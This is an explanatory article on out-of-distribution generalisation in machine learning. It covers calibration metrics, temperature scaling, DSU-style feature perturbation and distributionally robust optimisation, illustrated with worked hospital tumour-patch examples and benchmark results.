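# Uncertainty modelling for out-of-distribution generalisation, and whether calibrated uncertainty aids robustness

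## What do uncertainty and robustness mean here?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to answer correctly on data unlike its training data. Most models are worse at this than their test scores suggest. A classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed set, may get nearly every new image right when the images come from the same cameras, laboratories or countries as its training set, but do much worse when they come from elsewhere.

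One family of remedies represents uncertainty as probabilities instead of giving a single best guess. Researchers hope that a model with well-judged uncertainty will also be more robust, meaning that a change of data source harms its performance less. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "uncertainty" and "robust" mean, because researchers use both words for several different things.

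### A model moves to a new hospital

To see whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists look for tumour cells in thin, stained slices of lymph node. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on real changes of data source, includes small image patches cut from such slices at five hospitals. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard neural network trained on three of the hospitals correctly labelled 96.6% of new patches from them, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two. At the worse hospital, its advantage over chance was little more than a third of what it was at the training hospitals. The likely cause is a difference in how the hospitals stain the tissue, which is the main way hospitals differ in similar datasets.

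Each hospital in this example is a domain, or environment. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over patient information and true diagnoses. This is written P(X, Y), where X is the input (an image, a set of lab results) and Y is the label. In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) defines domain generalisation as training on one or more domains to perform well on another whose data are unavailable during training. The baseline for any method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training, which pools the data from all the known domains and minimises the average loss.

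No method is guaranteed to succeed at this task without some assumption about how the domains are related. Dwork and colleagues explain that if all the hospitals in the training data are identical and the next one differs markedly from them, the data contain no information about how to handle the difference.

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can change between hospitals. It factors as P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input. Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, for instance because a revised treatment protocol alters the outcome for patients with the same measurements.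 Under label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. In healthcare, mixtures of these shifts are more common than the pure cases.

The distinction matters because a correction for one kind of shift can be useless against another. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they reweight the training data to match, which is the standard correction for covariate shift. This barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors. The same patient produces different readings on them, so a given reading no longer carries the same risk of sepsis, and the measurements need to be recalibrated.

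A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in some domains and fails or reverses in others. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with lung cancer. Smoking has the same effect on cancer at every hospital, even though smoking habits vary between their patients. The marks that technicians put on X-rays, however, may correlate with cancer at one hospital but not at another. Stains can also create spurious correlations in tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) explains that staining leaves a signature of the medical centre in the image. If one centre supplies most of the tumour slides, its stain predicts tumour. A model trained with ERM tends to use such a feature because doing so lowers the average loss on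 the training data.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Lost accuracy would do less damage if the wrong answers came with low confidence, but often they do not. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes many of the errors that follow a move between hospitals as silent, meaning that the wrong outputs look as confident as the right ones.

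Confidence here means the probability that a classifier attaches to the label it selects. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the selected label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence.

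Calibration is relative to a population. Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a group of patients, half from each of two hospitals, and that 85% of them are ill at the first hospital and 95% at the second. For this group, the model is calibrated on the pooled data but not at either hospital. Wald and colleagues, who use these figures, treat the mismatch as a symptom of spurious correlation and build training methods on that idea.

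No finite dataset holds enough answers at exactly 83% confidence to check the condition directly. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is their mean confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size.

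Suppose the tumour model labels ten patches at its new hospital and a pathologist checks each one. If we group the model's predictions by confidence into five equal bins between 0 and 1, the two lowest bins stay empty, because the model picks the more likely of two labels and so its confidence is always at least 0.5.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
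| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 wrong, 0.94 right, 0.92 wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.74 right, 0.70 wrong, 0.66 right | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 right, 0.52 wrong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The bins hold 40%, 40% and 20% of the predictions, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.202. On average, confidence and accuracy are about 20 percentage points apart, and nearly all of that gap comes from the top bin.

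ECE depends on the choice of bins. With two bins instead of five, all ten predictions land in the upper one, where mean confidence is 0.778 and accuracy is 0.60, and ECE falls to 0.178. It falls even though the model is no better, because slight underconfidence in the middle group now cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this sensitivity to binning as a major limitation of ECE.

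### Perfectly calibrated and useless

A worse problem is that a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients have some disease, and a model ignores its input and gives every patient a 0.3 probability of being ill. The model is perfectly calibrated because exactly 30% of the patients given that probability are ill. As a classifier, it labels everyone healthy with confidence 0.7, so it is right 70% of the time but never finds a sick patient. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that classifiers that assign the overall class frequencies to every case have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

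A climatological forecast is based on historical weather records and ignores current conditions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use it as one example of why calibration alone is not enough. They recommend that forecasts be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated, where a sharp forecast concentrates probability on few outcomes.

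For yes-or-no outcomes, Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, set out how the two properties combine:

mean squared error = Var(Y) − sharpness + miscalibration

Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome, which no model can change. Sharpness is the variance of the true illness rate across groups of patients, where each group receives the same output from the model. Miscalibration is the mean squared difference between each output and the true illness rate among the patients who receive it.

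With 30% of patients ill, Var(Y) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The base-rate model has zero sharpness and zero miscalibration, so its error is 0.21. A second calibrated model assigns 0.9 to a quarter of the patients and 0.1 to the rest, so its outputs also average 0.3. Its sharpness is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, so its error is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09, and its accuracy is 90%. ECE does not distinguish the two models because it is zero for both.

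Reporting accuracy next to ECE would expose the base-rate model, but a model can keep its accuracy and reach a low ECE with uninformative confidences. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) describes a procedure that keeps all of a model's answers and replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy on held-out data. In the example of the ten patches above, each answer would get a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten would still be right and ECE would be zero, but the confidences would no longer help the pathologist decide which patches to check again. The paper recommends always reporting calibration error together with a measure such as squared error or log-likelihood, which penalises the loss of sharpness.

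### Why temperature scaling leaves the answers alone

The most popular way to correct calibration after training is temperature scaling. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Setting T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and they approach equality as T grows. If T is below 1, the top label's probability moves towards 1.

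Say a tissue classifier has three possible labels (tumour, inflammation, healthy) and produces these scores for two patches:

| Scores, in that order | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 2 | Selected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A: 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | Tumour at both |
| Patch B: 2, 3, 0 | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 | 0.331, 0.547, 0.122 | Inflammation at both |

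Confidence drops from 87% to 67% on patch A and from 71% to 55% on patch B. The predicted labels stay the same at any temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. If the true label of patch B is tumour, the classifier is wrong both before and after scaling, but less confident after.

Practitioners fit T on labelled data that the network did not train on, choosing the value that gives the true labels the highest likelihood. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T. They also prove that among methods that transform the scores linearly, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes which label is selected. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the scores by a fitted matrix and adds an offset to each, can change the label. Fitting T this way assumes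 that the fitting data and later data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted at the old hospital is not guaranteed to work at the new one.

Better calibration does not by itself raise accuracy. Temperature scaling can give a badly overconfident model a low ECE without correcting any of its answers. Recalibration with an offset is a partial exception, because it can change the predicted label in borderline cases. If a disease is twice as common at the new hospital, raising all the predicted probabilities of disease may well correct some answers. But that correction depends on knowing the new hospital's disease rate, which nobody knows in domain generalisation.

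Any gain in accuracy therefore needs a further mechanism that changes which label the model ranks first. For example, training might reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, or several models might correct one another's mistakes by voting. When a method improves both calibration and OOD accuracy, it is worth identifying which part of the method improved accuracy.

### Uncertain about what?

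ECE and temperature scaling deal with uncertainty about a single answer, such as whether a patch contains tumour. Some of that uncertainty would remain for a perfect model at a familiar hospital, because some patches are ambiguous.

Uncertainty about which model is right is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. Many settings of a network's parameters may fit the data from the training hospitals about equally well but disagree at a new one. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, a model remains a candidate only if its error is low enough on every training domain. Without further assumptions, the training data give no reason to prefer one remaining candidate over another on an unseen domain. A single model's confidence may not reflect this uncertainty at all. If five of ten remaining models label a patch tumour with 99% confidence and the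 other five label it healthy with 99% confidence, each model is almost certain, but their average probability of tumour is 50%.

The next domain is also uncertain. A new hospital may resemble the old ones, or its stain may be unlike anything in the training data. One way to model this is to treat hospitals as random draws from a distribution over domains, so that the known ones carry information about what is likely to come. Another, used by Dwork and colleagues, is to assume nothing about how the next domain arises and prepare for the worst case. In either case, the uncertainty affects how to train the model, before any patient at the new hospital has been seen.

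### Robust in what sense?

The claim that uncertainty aids robustness can mean that it helps a model give more correct answers on unseen domains. The measure is OOD accuracy, such as the 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals. A method can greatly improve a model's confidence estimates without changing its accuracy, as temperature scaling does.

Robustness can also mean that a model's confidence stays calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence at the new hospital are still right 80% of the time. A model may be robust in this sense despite poor accuracy, as long as its confidence falls to match. Doctors who know that the model is now right only two times in three are better off than doctors who still believe it is right 97% of the time.

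The claim can also be about reducing harm. Guo and colleagues suggest that an automated diagnosis system should hand a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low, and that a self-driving car unsure about an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors. This can reduce harm even if the model's answers don't improve, as long as its errors are concentrated in the cases it hands over. That depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration.

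The ten patches show how this can fail. Suppose the hospital accepts every answer with confidence above 0.8 and sends the other six patches to a pathologist. The pathologist catches two of the model's four errors, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. Six patches picked at random would have contained 2.4 errors on average, so the confidence scores did slightly worse than chance. Temperature scaling would not help, because with only two labels it keeps the patches in the same order of confidence, and the same six would be the least certain.

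## How can uncertainty about the next domain be built into training?

Developers don't know which hospital will use their model next. One response is to vary the training images in the ways that a new hospital's images might differ, and to estimate from the known data how large those differences could be. *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a method, called DSU ("domain shifts with uncertainty"). During training, DSU randomly changes the style of each image but keeps its label.

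### Style as a mean and a standard deviation

DSU works inside convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images. Each layer turns the image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel detects one learned pattern, such as a vertical edge or a pinkish patch, and each number in its grid, called an activation, measures how strongly that pattern appears at one place in the image.

The mean and standard deviation of a channel's activations carry much of an image's style, including its colour, texture and contrast, while the arrangement of high and low activations carries more of the content. Researchers had already used this to make photographs look like paintings. Giving one image's channels the means and standard deviations of another's changes the style but keeps the objects recognisable. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) plotted these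 statistics for photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The statistics clustered by domain in the earlier parts of the network and by label in the last part.

DSU treats both statistics as uncertain. Networks train on small batches of images, and for each image i in a batch of B, DSU computes the channel's mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. It then measures how much these vary from image to image:

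U² = (1/B) × Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

V² = (1/B) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

Here m̄ and s̄ are the batch averages. U and V become the widths of two Gaussian distributions, one around the image's own mean and one around its own standard deviation. DSU draws new statistics from them:

mᵢ′ = mᵢ + a × U and sᵢ′ = sᵢ + b × V, with a and b drawn from N(0, 1)

Every activation x in that channel of the image then becomes

x′ = sᵢ′ × (x − mᵢ) / sᵢ + mᵢ′

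The fraction removes the old style, and the rest of the formula applies the new one. The random values are drawn separately for each image and channel. Li and colleagues insert this step at six points in the network and apply it with a probability of 0.5. They remove it at test time, leaving an ordinary network with no extra parameters.

### One channel in numbers

Suppose one channel of the tumour model responds to pink stain, and its means for the four patches in a batch are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5 and the squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so U = √0.05 = 0.224. A draw of a = +1 raises the second patch's mean from 0.4 to 0.624. If the four patches' standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, then V = √0.005 = 0.071, and a draw of b = −1 lowers the second patch's standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.129.

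A spot in the second patch with an activation of 0.7 lies (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1.5 standard deviations above the patch's mean. The change keeps it 1.5 standard deviations above the mean but moves its value to 0.129 × 1.5 + 0.624 = 0.818. A paler spot with an activation of 0.3 moves to 0.559. The later layers therefore receive a patch that is pinker overall and has less contrast, though the first spot is still the pinker of the two. A patch that the pathologist labelled as tumour keeps that label, so the network has to reach the same answer under a different stain. The draws will be different the next time this patch comes up in training.

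### What DSU gains

PACS, a standard benchmark for domain generalisation, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles. Li and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small network pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary training (ERM), DSU and MixStyle, Zhou and colleagues' method of blending the statistics of two images.

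| Unseen style | ERM | MixStyle | DSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 74.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| Cartoon | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| Photo | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Sketch | 68.7 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Average | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |

DSU adds about nine points on paintings and sketches but loses a little on photos. Li and colleagues suspect the loss occurs because the network was pretrained on many photos, and ordinary training preserves more of what it learned from them. Similarly, on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, average accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1% while accuracy on real-world photos fell from 76.2% to 75.1%.

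The method also helped on different tasks. Li and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto 5, then tested it on Cityscapes, a set of real street photos, mostly from Germany. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. The method raised mIoU from 37.0 to 43.1, compared with 40.3 for MixStyle. They also tested person re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras. When they trained on the Market1501 dataset and tested on DukeMTMC, mean average precision, which is higher when the right pictures come near the top of the search results, rose from 25.8 to 32.0. In the opposite direction, it rose from 26.7 to 32.4.

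The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to ordinary photos. Error fell from 76.2 to 73.4, on a scale where 100 is the error of an older network, AlexNet. APR, a more specialised method, reached 65.0 alone and 64.1 when combined with DSU.

### How much noise, and in which channels?

If the benefit comes from random changes of style, carefully estimating U and V might be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the estimated widths with fixed ones and by changing how DSU uses the estimates.

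| Noise on the statistics | PACS accuracy | GTA5 to Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| Fixed width 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Fixed width 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| Fixed width 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |
| Fixed width 0.001 | 79.1 | 38.9 |
| Estimated, same width for all channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
| Estimated per channel, uniform noise | 81.9 | 41.6 |
| Estimated per channel, Gaussian noise (DSU) | 84.1 | 43.1 |

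On PACS, noise of width 1 is worse than no noise. The best fixed width gains 2.2 points, and estimating a width for each channel gains another 2.9. The 2.9 points may overstate the benefit of estimating widths, because the fixed widths are a factor of ten apart and a width between 0.1 and 1 might have done better. On the street scenes, even noise of width 0.001 appears to add almost two points. Such tiny noise should do very little, so differences of that size may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

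Giving every channel the same average width lowers the PACS score by 3.9 points, so per-channel widths do help. The reason may simply be that channels differ in scale. A shift of 0.2 is trivial for a channel whose means range up to 10, but it severely distorts one whose means never exceed 0.1. Per-channel widths would prevent that mismatch even if they held no information about future domains.

Li and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise works better than uniform noise because its range is unlimited, which allows an occasional large shift. But uniform noise between −U and U is also weaker on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.58 × U, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range.

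### Swapping, blending and correlated noise

Several related methods alter the same statistics without estimating a width. One of them, pAdaIN, swaps statistics between images in the batch. If the second patch in the example trades with the fourth, its mean jumps from 0.4 to 0.8. MixStyle takes a weighted average instead:

m₂′ = λ × m₂ + (1 − λ) × m₄

It treats the standard deviations in the same way. With λ = 0.75 the new mean is 0.5, and any weight would keep it between 0.4 and 0.8. DSU has no such limit, so a draw of +2 would give the patch a mean of 0.847, higher than that of any patch in the batch.

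MixStyle is also more sensitive than DSU to where in the network it is applied. Zhou and colleagues got 82.8% on PACS by applying it after the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks, but only 75.6% when they added the fourth, below their ERM baseline of 79.5%. The statistics in the last block reflect the label, so blending them between images mixes up the classes. DSU did best when Li and colleagues applied it everywhere, including after the last block, perhaps because its noise is centred on the image's own statistics and does not pull them towards those of another class.

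A weakness of DSU is that it draws each channel's noise independently. Suppose that one channel responds to pink and another to purple, and that the two rise and fall together in every training patch. DSU may raise one and lower the other, producing a stain unlike any in the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization with Correlated Style Uncertainty*, found strong correlations between the 128 channels of one layer, with a few directions accounting for most of the variation. Their method, correlated style uncertainty (CSU), estimates the covariance matrix C of the channel means and draws noise that has the same correlations:

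m′ = m + λ × C^(1/2) z

Here m lists the means of all the channels, z is a list of independent standard normal draws, and λ is a random strength between 0 and 1. CSU treats the standard deviations the same way. If C had no correlations and λ were always 1, this would be DSU. CSU reached 85.2% on PACS. Its estimate of C is rough because a batch of 64 images can show at most 64 independent directions of variation among 128 channels.

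All of these methods perturb images without checking which changes are hard for the network. Qiao and Peng (2021), in *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains*, instead train a second network to choose perturbations that are hard for the first, which is close to training against a worst case. The perturbations grow during training, so the main network trains on easy invented domains before hard ones. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) extends the idea to labels, on the grounds that changing an image's features also makes its correct label less certain. DSU treats the label as certain even when the sampled change is extreme.

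### Uncertainty or variety?

Most of the evidence suggests that DSU works by making the training data more varied, and that its uncertainty estimate mainly sets a sensible amount of variation. MixStyle does not model uncertainty, yet in the comparison by Li and colleagues it gains 3.8 points on PACS, compared with 5.1 for DSU.

The estimate carries little information about domains, because it measures differences between images and ignores where they came from. Suppose hospital A supplied the patches with means 0.2 and 0.4, and hospital B those with 0.6 and 0.8. The hospitals then average 0.3 and 0.7, four-fifths of the variance in this channel lies between them, and U is 0.224. If A had supplied 0.2 and 0.8, and B 0.4 and 0.6, U would be the same, but both hospitals would average 0.5 and none of the variance would lie between them.

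Differences between domains seem to be more valuable than differences within one. When Zhou and colleagues allowed MixStyle to blend only images from the same domain, it scored 80.4% on PACS, barely above ERM. Random pairs gave 82.8%, and pairs from different domains gave 83.7%. But more variety does not always help. In *ConstStyle*, Tran, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found cases where a network trained on fewer domains did better on an unseen one. Their method converts training and test images to a single common style.

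There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that DSU needs the language of uncertainty. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization*, an extension of the original paper, analyse DSU in a linear model with squared error. They conclude that its average effect is to add a penalty on the model's weights. The simplest case has one channel with mean m, a prediction w × m + c and a true value y. Averaging over the random draw a gives

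E[(w(m + aU) + c − y)²] = (wm + c − y)² + w²U²

The cross term vanishes because a averages zero. With U² = 0.05, a weight of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, while a weight of 0.5 adds 0.0125. Training therefore discourages the model from relying on a channel whose mean varies a lot between images. Anyone could add this penalty directly without considering unknown domains. Deep networks are not linear, so the equivalence is at best approximate for them, but it plausibly explains how random noise makes a model less dependent on style.

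The finished model also doesn't express any uncertainty about domains. Without the DSU step, it processes a patch with an unfamiliar stain like any other, and its confidence comes from the usual softmax. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and similar scores, not calibration, so their results support the claim that uncertainty aids robustness only if robustness means more correct answers.

The 2023 version, DSU++, does check whether a test image looks unfamiliar. It stores the average and spread of each statistic over the training data. If a test image's statistic lies more than one spread from the average, the method moves it halfway back to the edge of that range. With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.224, the range runs from 0.276 to 0.724, so a patch with a mean of 0.9 is 0.176 outside it and moves to 0.812. Combined with DSU, this correction raised accuracy on PACS to 85.2%. Applied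 to a network trained without DSU, it gave 82.3%, nearly two-thirds of DSU's gain with no noise in training. The stored range could also be used to warn the user that an image is unfamiliar, but DSU++ uses it only for this correction.

### How well do the gains hold up?

Zhang and colleagues re-ran DSU to compare it with CSU, using MixStyle's code framework for person re-identification. With ResNet-50 trained on Market1501 and tested on DukeMTMC, DSU scored 21.2 and MixStyle 23.8, the reverse of the order Li and colleagues had found. With OSNet, a network specialised for the task, DSU scored higher than MixStyle on this test but lower when the two datasets were swapped. DSU beat ordinary training (ERM) in all four comparisons, so its advantage over ERM looks more reliable than its advantage over MixStyle.

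Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on the tumour patches from five hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn. Average accuracy was 93.4% for ERM, 94.5% for DSU, 94.7% for pAdaIN and 95.1% for CSU. Even ERM did far better than the network in the earlier example, which reached 67% to 79% at unseen hospitals. Zhang and colleagues trained on four hospitals instead of three and started from a pretrained network, and differences like these may matter more than the choice of perturbation method.

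*Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) tests three of DSU's relatives, though not DSU itself. Almouradi and Aptoula trained ResNet-50 to recognise objects such as ships, trees and buildings in aerial images, holding out each of three datasets in turn and repeating every run with five random seeds. Mean average precision was 66.5 for ERM, 69.5 for MixStyle, 70.2 for CSU and 69.0 for EFDMix, which blends the whole distribution of activations. On one held-out dataset, though, ERM scored 77.5, CSU only 0.7 points more, and MixStyle and EFDMix slightly less. That dataset already mixes images from many sensors, so its styles probably overlapped more with the training data.

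A network trained on the held-out dataset itself averaged 95.4, so most of the gap remained. Almouradi and Aptoula point out that the datasets also differ in resolution and in which objects appear together, which changing channel statistics cannot correct. They also criticise these methods for treating each image as having a single style. In a picture of a harbour, blending can give the ships the dark, even look of open water. Their own version, which changes the style of each kind of object separately, reached 71.5.

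Fan and colleagues also object that DSU and its relatives can add little when all the training images come from one source, because these methods get their variety from differences between those images (reported in Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues' 2026 review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*). If the four patches had means of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, U would be 0.007, and a new hospital with a mean of 0.8 would be more than 40 times U from their average. However, the objection depends on how uniform the source is. In the street-scene experiment, DSU still gained 6.1 points with the video game as its only source, probably because the game's scenes are varied.

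The size of the gain also depends on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat. In DomainBed, a 2021 test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, no algorithm beat ERM by more than 1%. DomainBed predates DSU, but DSU's own results show the same sensitivity. Changing the batch size from 64 to 16 raises ERM's accuracy on PACS from 79.0% to 81.0%. DSU reaches 84.9% at the smaller size, so its lead shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.9.

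Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's strength to the benchmarks. In most of them, a single classifier can be right in every domain, since a dog is labelled a dog in both photos and sketches. Under concept shift, there may be no such classifier. DSU doesn't help in that case, because it trains the network to give the same answer whatever the style. It could even do harm if the style is evidence of the label, for example if diseased tissue takes up more stain.

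The results for DSU and its relatives come mostly from ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, so they don't show how much a far larger pretrained model would gain. Using a bigger network can help as much as using DSU. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 85.5% on PACS for ordinary training with ResNet-50, against 84.1% for DSU with ResNet-18. The small loss on photos may mean that DSU helps less where pretraining has already covered the test style, and models trained on huge collections of captioned images have been trained on many paintings and sketches as well. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even these large models lose accuracy in specialised fields, and that their training on ordinary colour images may suit thermal imagery poorly. Perturbing styles may help more in those fields.

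## How can a model be trained for a set of possible domains?

DSU varies the training images without requiring users to specify which new domains they think are possible. Other methods start by defining a set of distributions that the model might encounter, then choose the model that does best across the whole set.

What counts as "best" is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose that developers have two tumour models and know their error rates at three hospitals:

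| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.207 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.227 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Model A has the better average and median, and model B has the better worst case. Which one makes fewer mistakes in use depends on the share of patients from each hospital. If hospitals 1 and 2 supply equal numbers of patients, model B makes fewer mistakes once hospital 3 supplies more than about 41% of the total.

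### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst case is least bad:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)] ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the uncertainty set 𝒬 contains every distribution the developers want to prepare for. The inner step finds the distribution in 𝒬 on which the model has the highest expected loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters to make that loss as low as possible. If 𝒬 contained only the training distribution, the goal would be the same as in ordinary training (ERM).

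Everything depends on 𝒬. One common choice is a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a large ball can make a model too pessimistic, because it ends up preparing for implausible distributions. They use group DRO instead, where 𝒬 contains only mixtures of known groups, such as hospitals. A model's expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of its losses on the groups, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The problem therefore simplifies to

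min over θ of [ max over groups g of E_g[loss(θ; X, Y)] ]

In the example, group DRO chooses model B, because 0.24 is less than 0.40.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to clinical data in which patients have had different combinations of tests. The share of patients with each combination in the training data reflects which tests doctors ordered in the past, and these shares may be different when the model is used. Group DRO trains the model for any mix of the combinations.

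To train such a model, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight. As training goes on, they multiply each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. If the three hospitals start with equal weights and η is 1, model A's errors would change the weights to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, giving hospital 3 more influence on the next change to the parameters.

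They tested the method on data with known spurious correlations. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men are rare. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

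| Dataset | ERM | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, most of the gain in worst-group accuracy came from giving rare groups equal weight, but that did not work on MultiNLI.

These gains depend on strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves the loss near zero in all groups and no worst group to improve. When networks were trained that way on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. The network still overfits small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues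 also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### When robust training changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise a more basic objection. They prove that, for classification, DRO can produce the same classifier as ordinary training when the set of distributions is defined by an f-divergence. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution's weights differ from another's.

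A simple case shows why. Suppose that 𝒬 contains every distribution that at most doubles the weight of any patient, and that the three hospitals are equally large. The worst distribution for a model doubles the weight of every patient the model gets wrong. Model A's error rises from 0.207 to 0.413 and model B's from 0.227 to 0.453. Both errors double, so model A is better under the robust criterion, as it is under the plain average. Hu and colleagues show that the two criteria rank models the same way for f-divergence sets generally, as long as the worst-case error stays below 1.

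Networks train on smooth substitutes for error counts, such as cross-entropy, but the problem remains. For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues prove that any solution DRO reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises bad mistakes more heavily, which mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. This objection applies only to classification. In regression, developers can train and test with the same loss, so DRO may give robustness in that loss.

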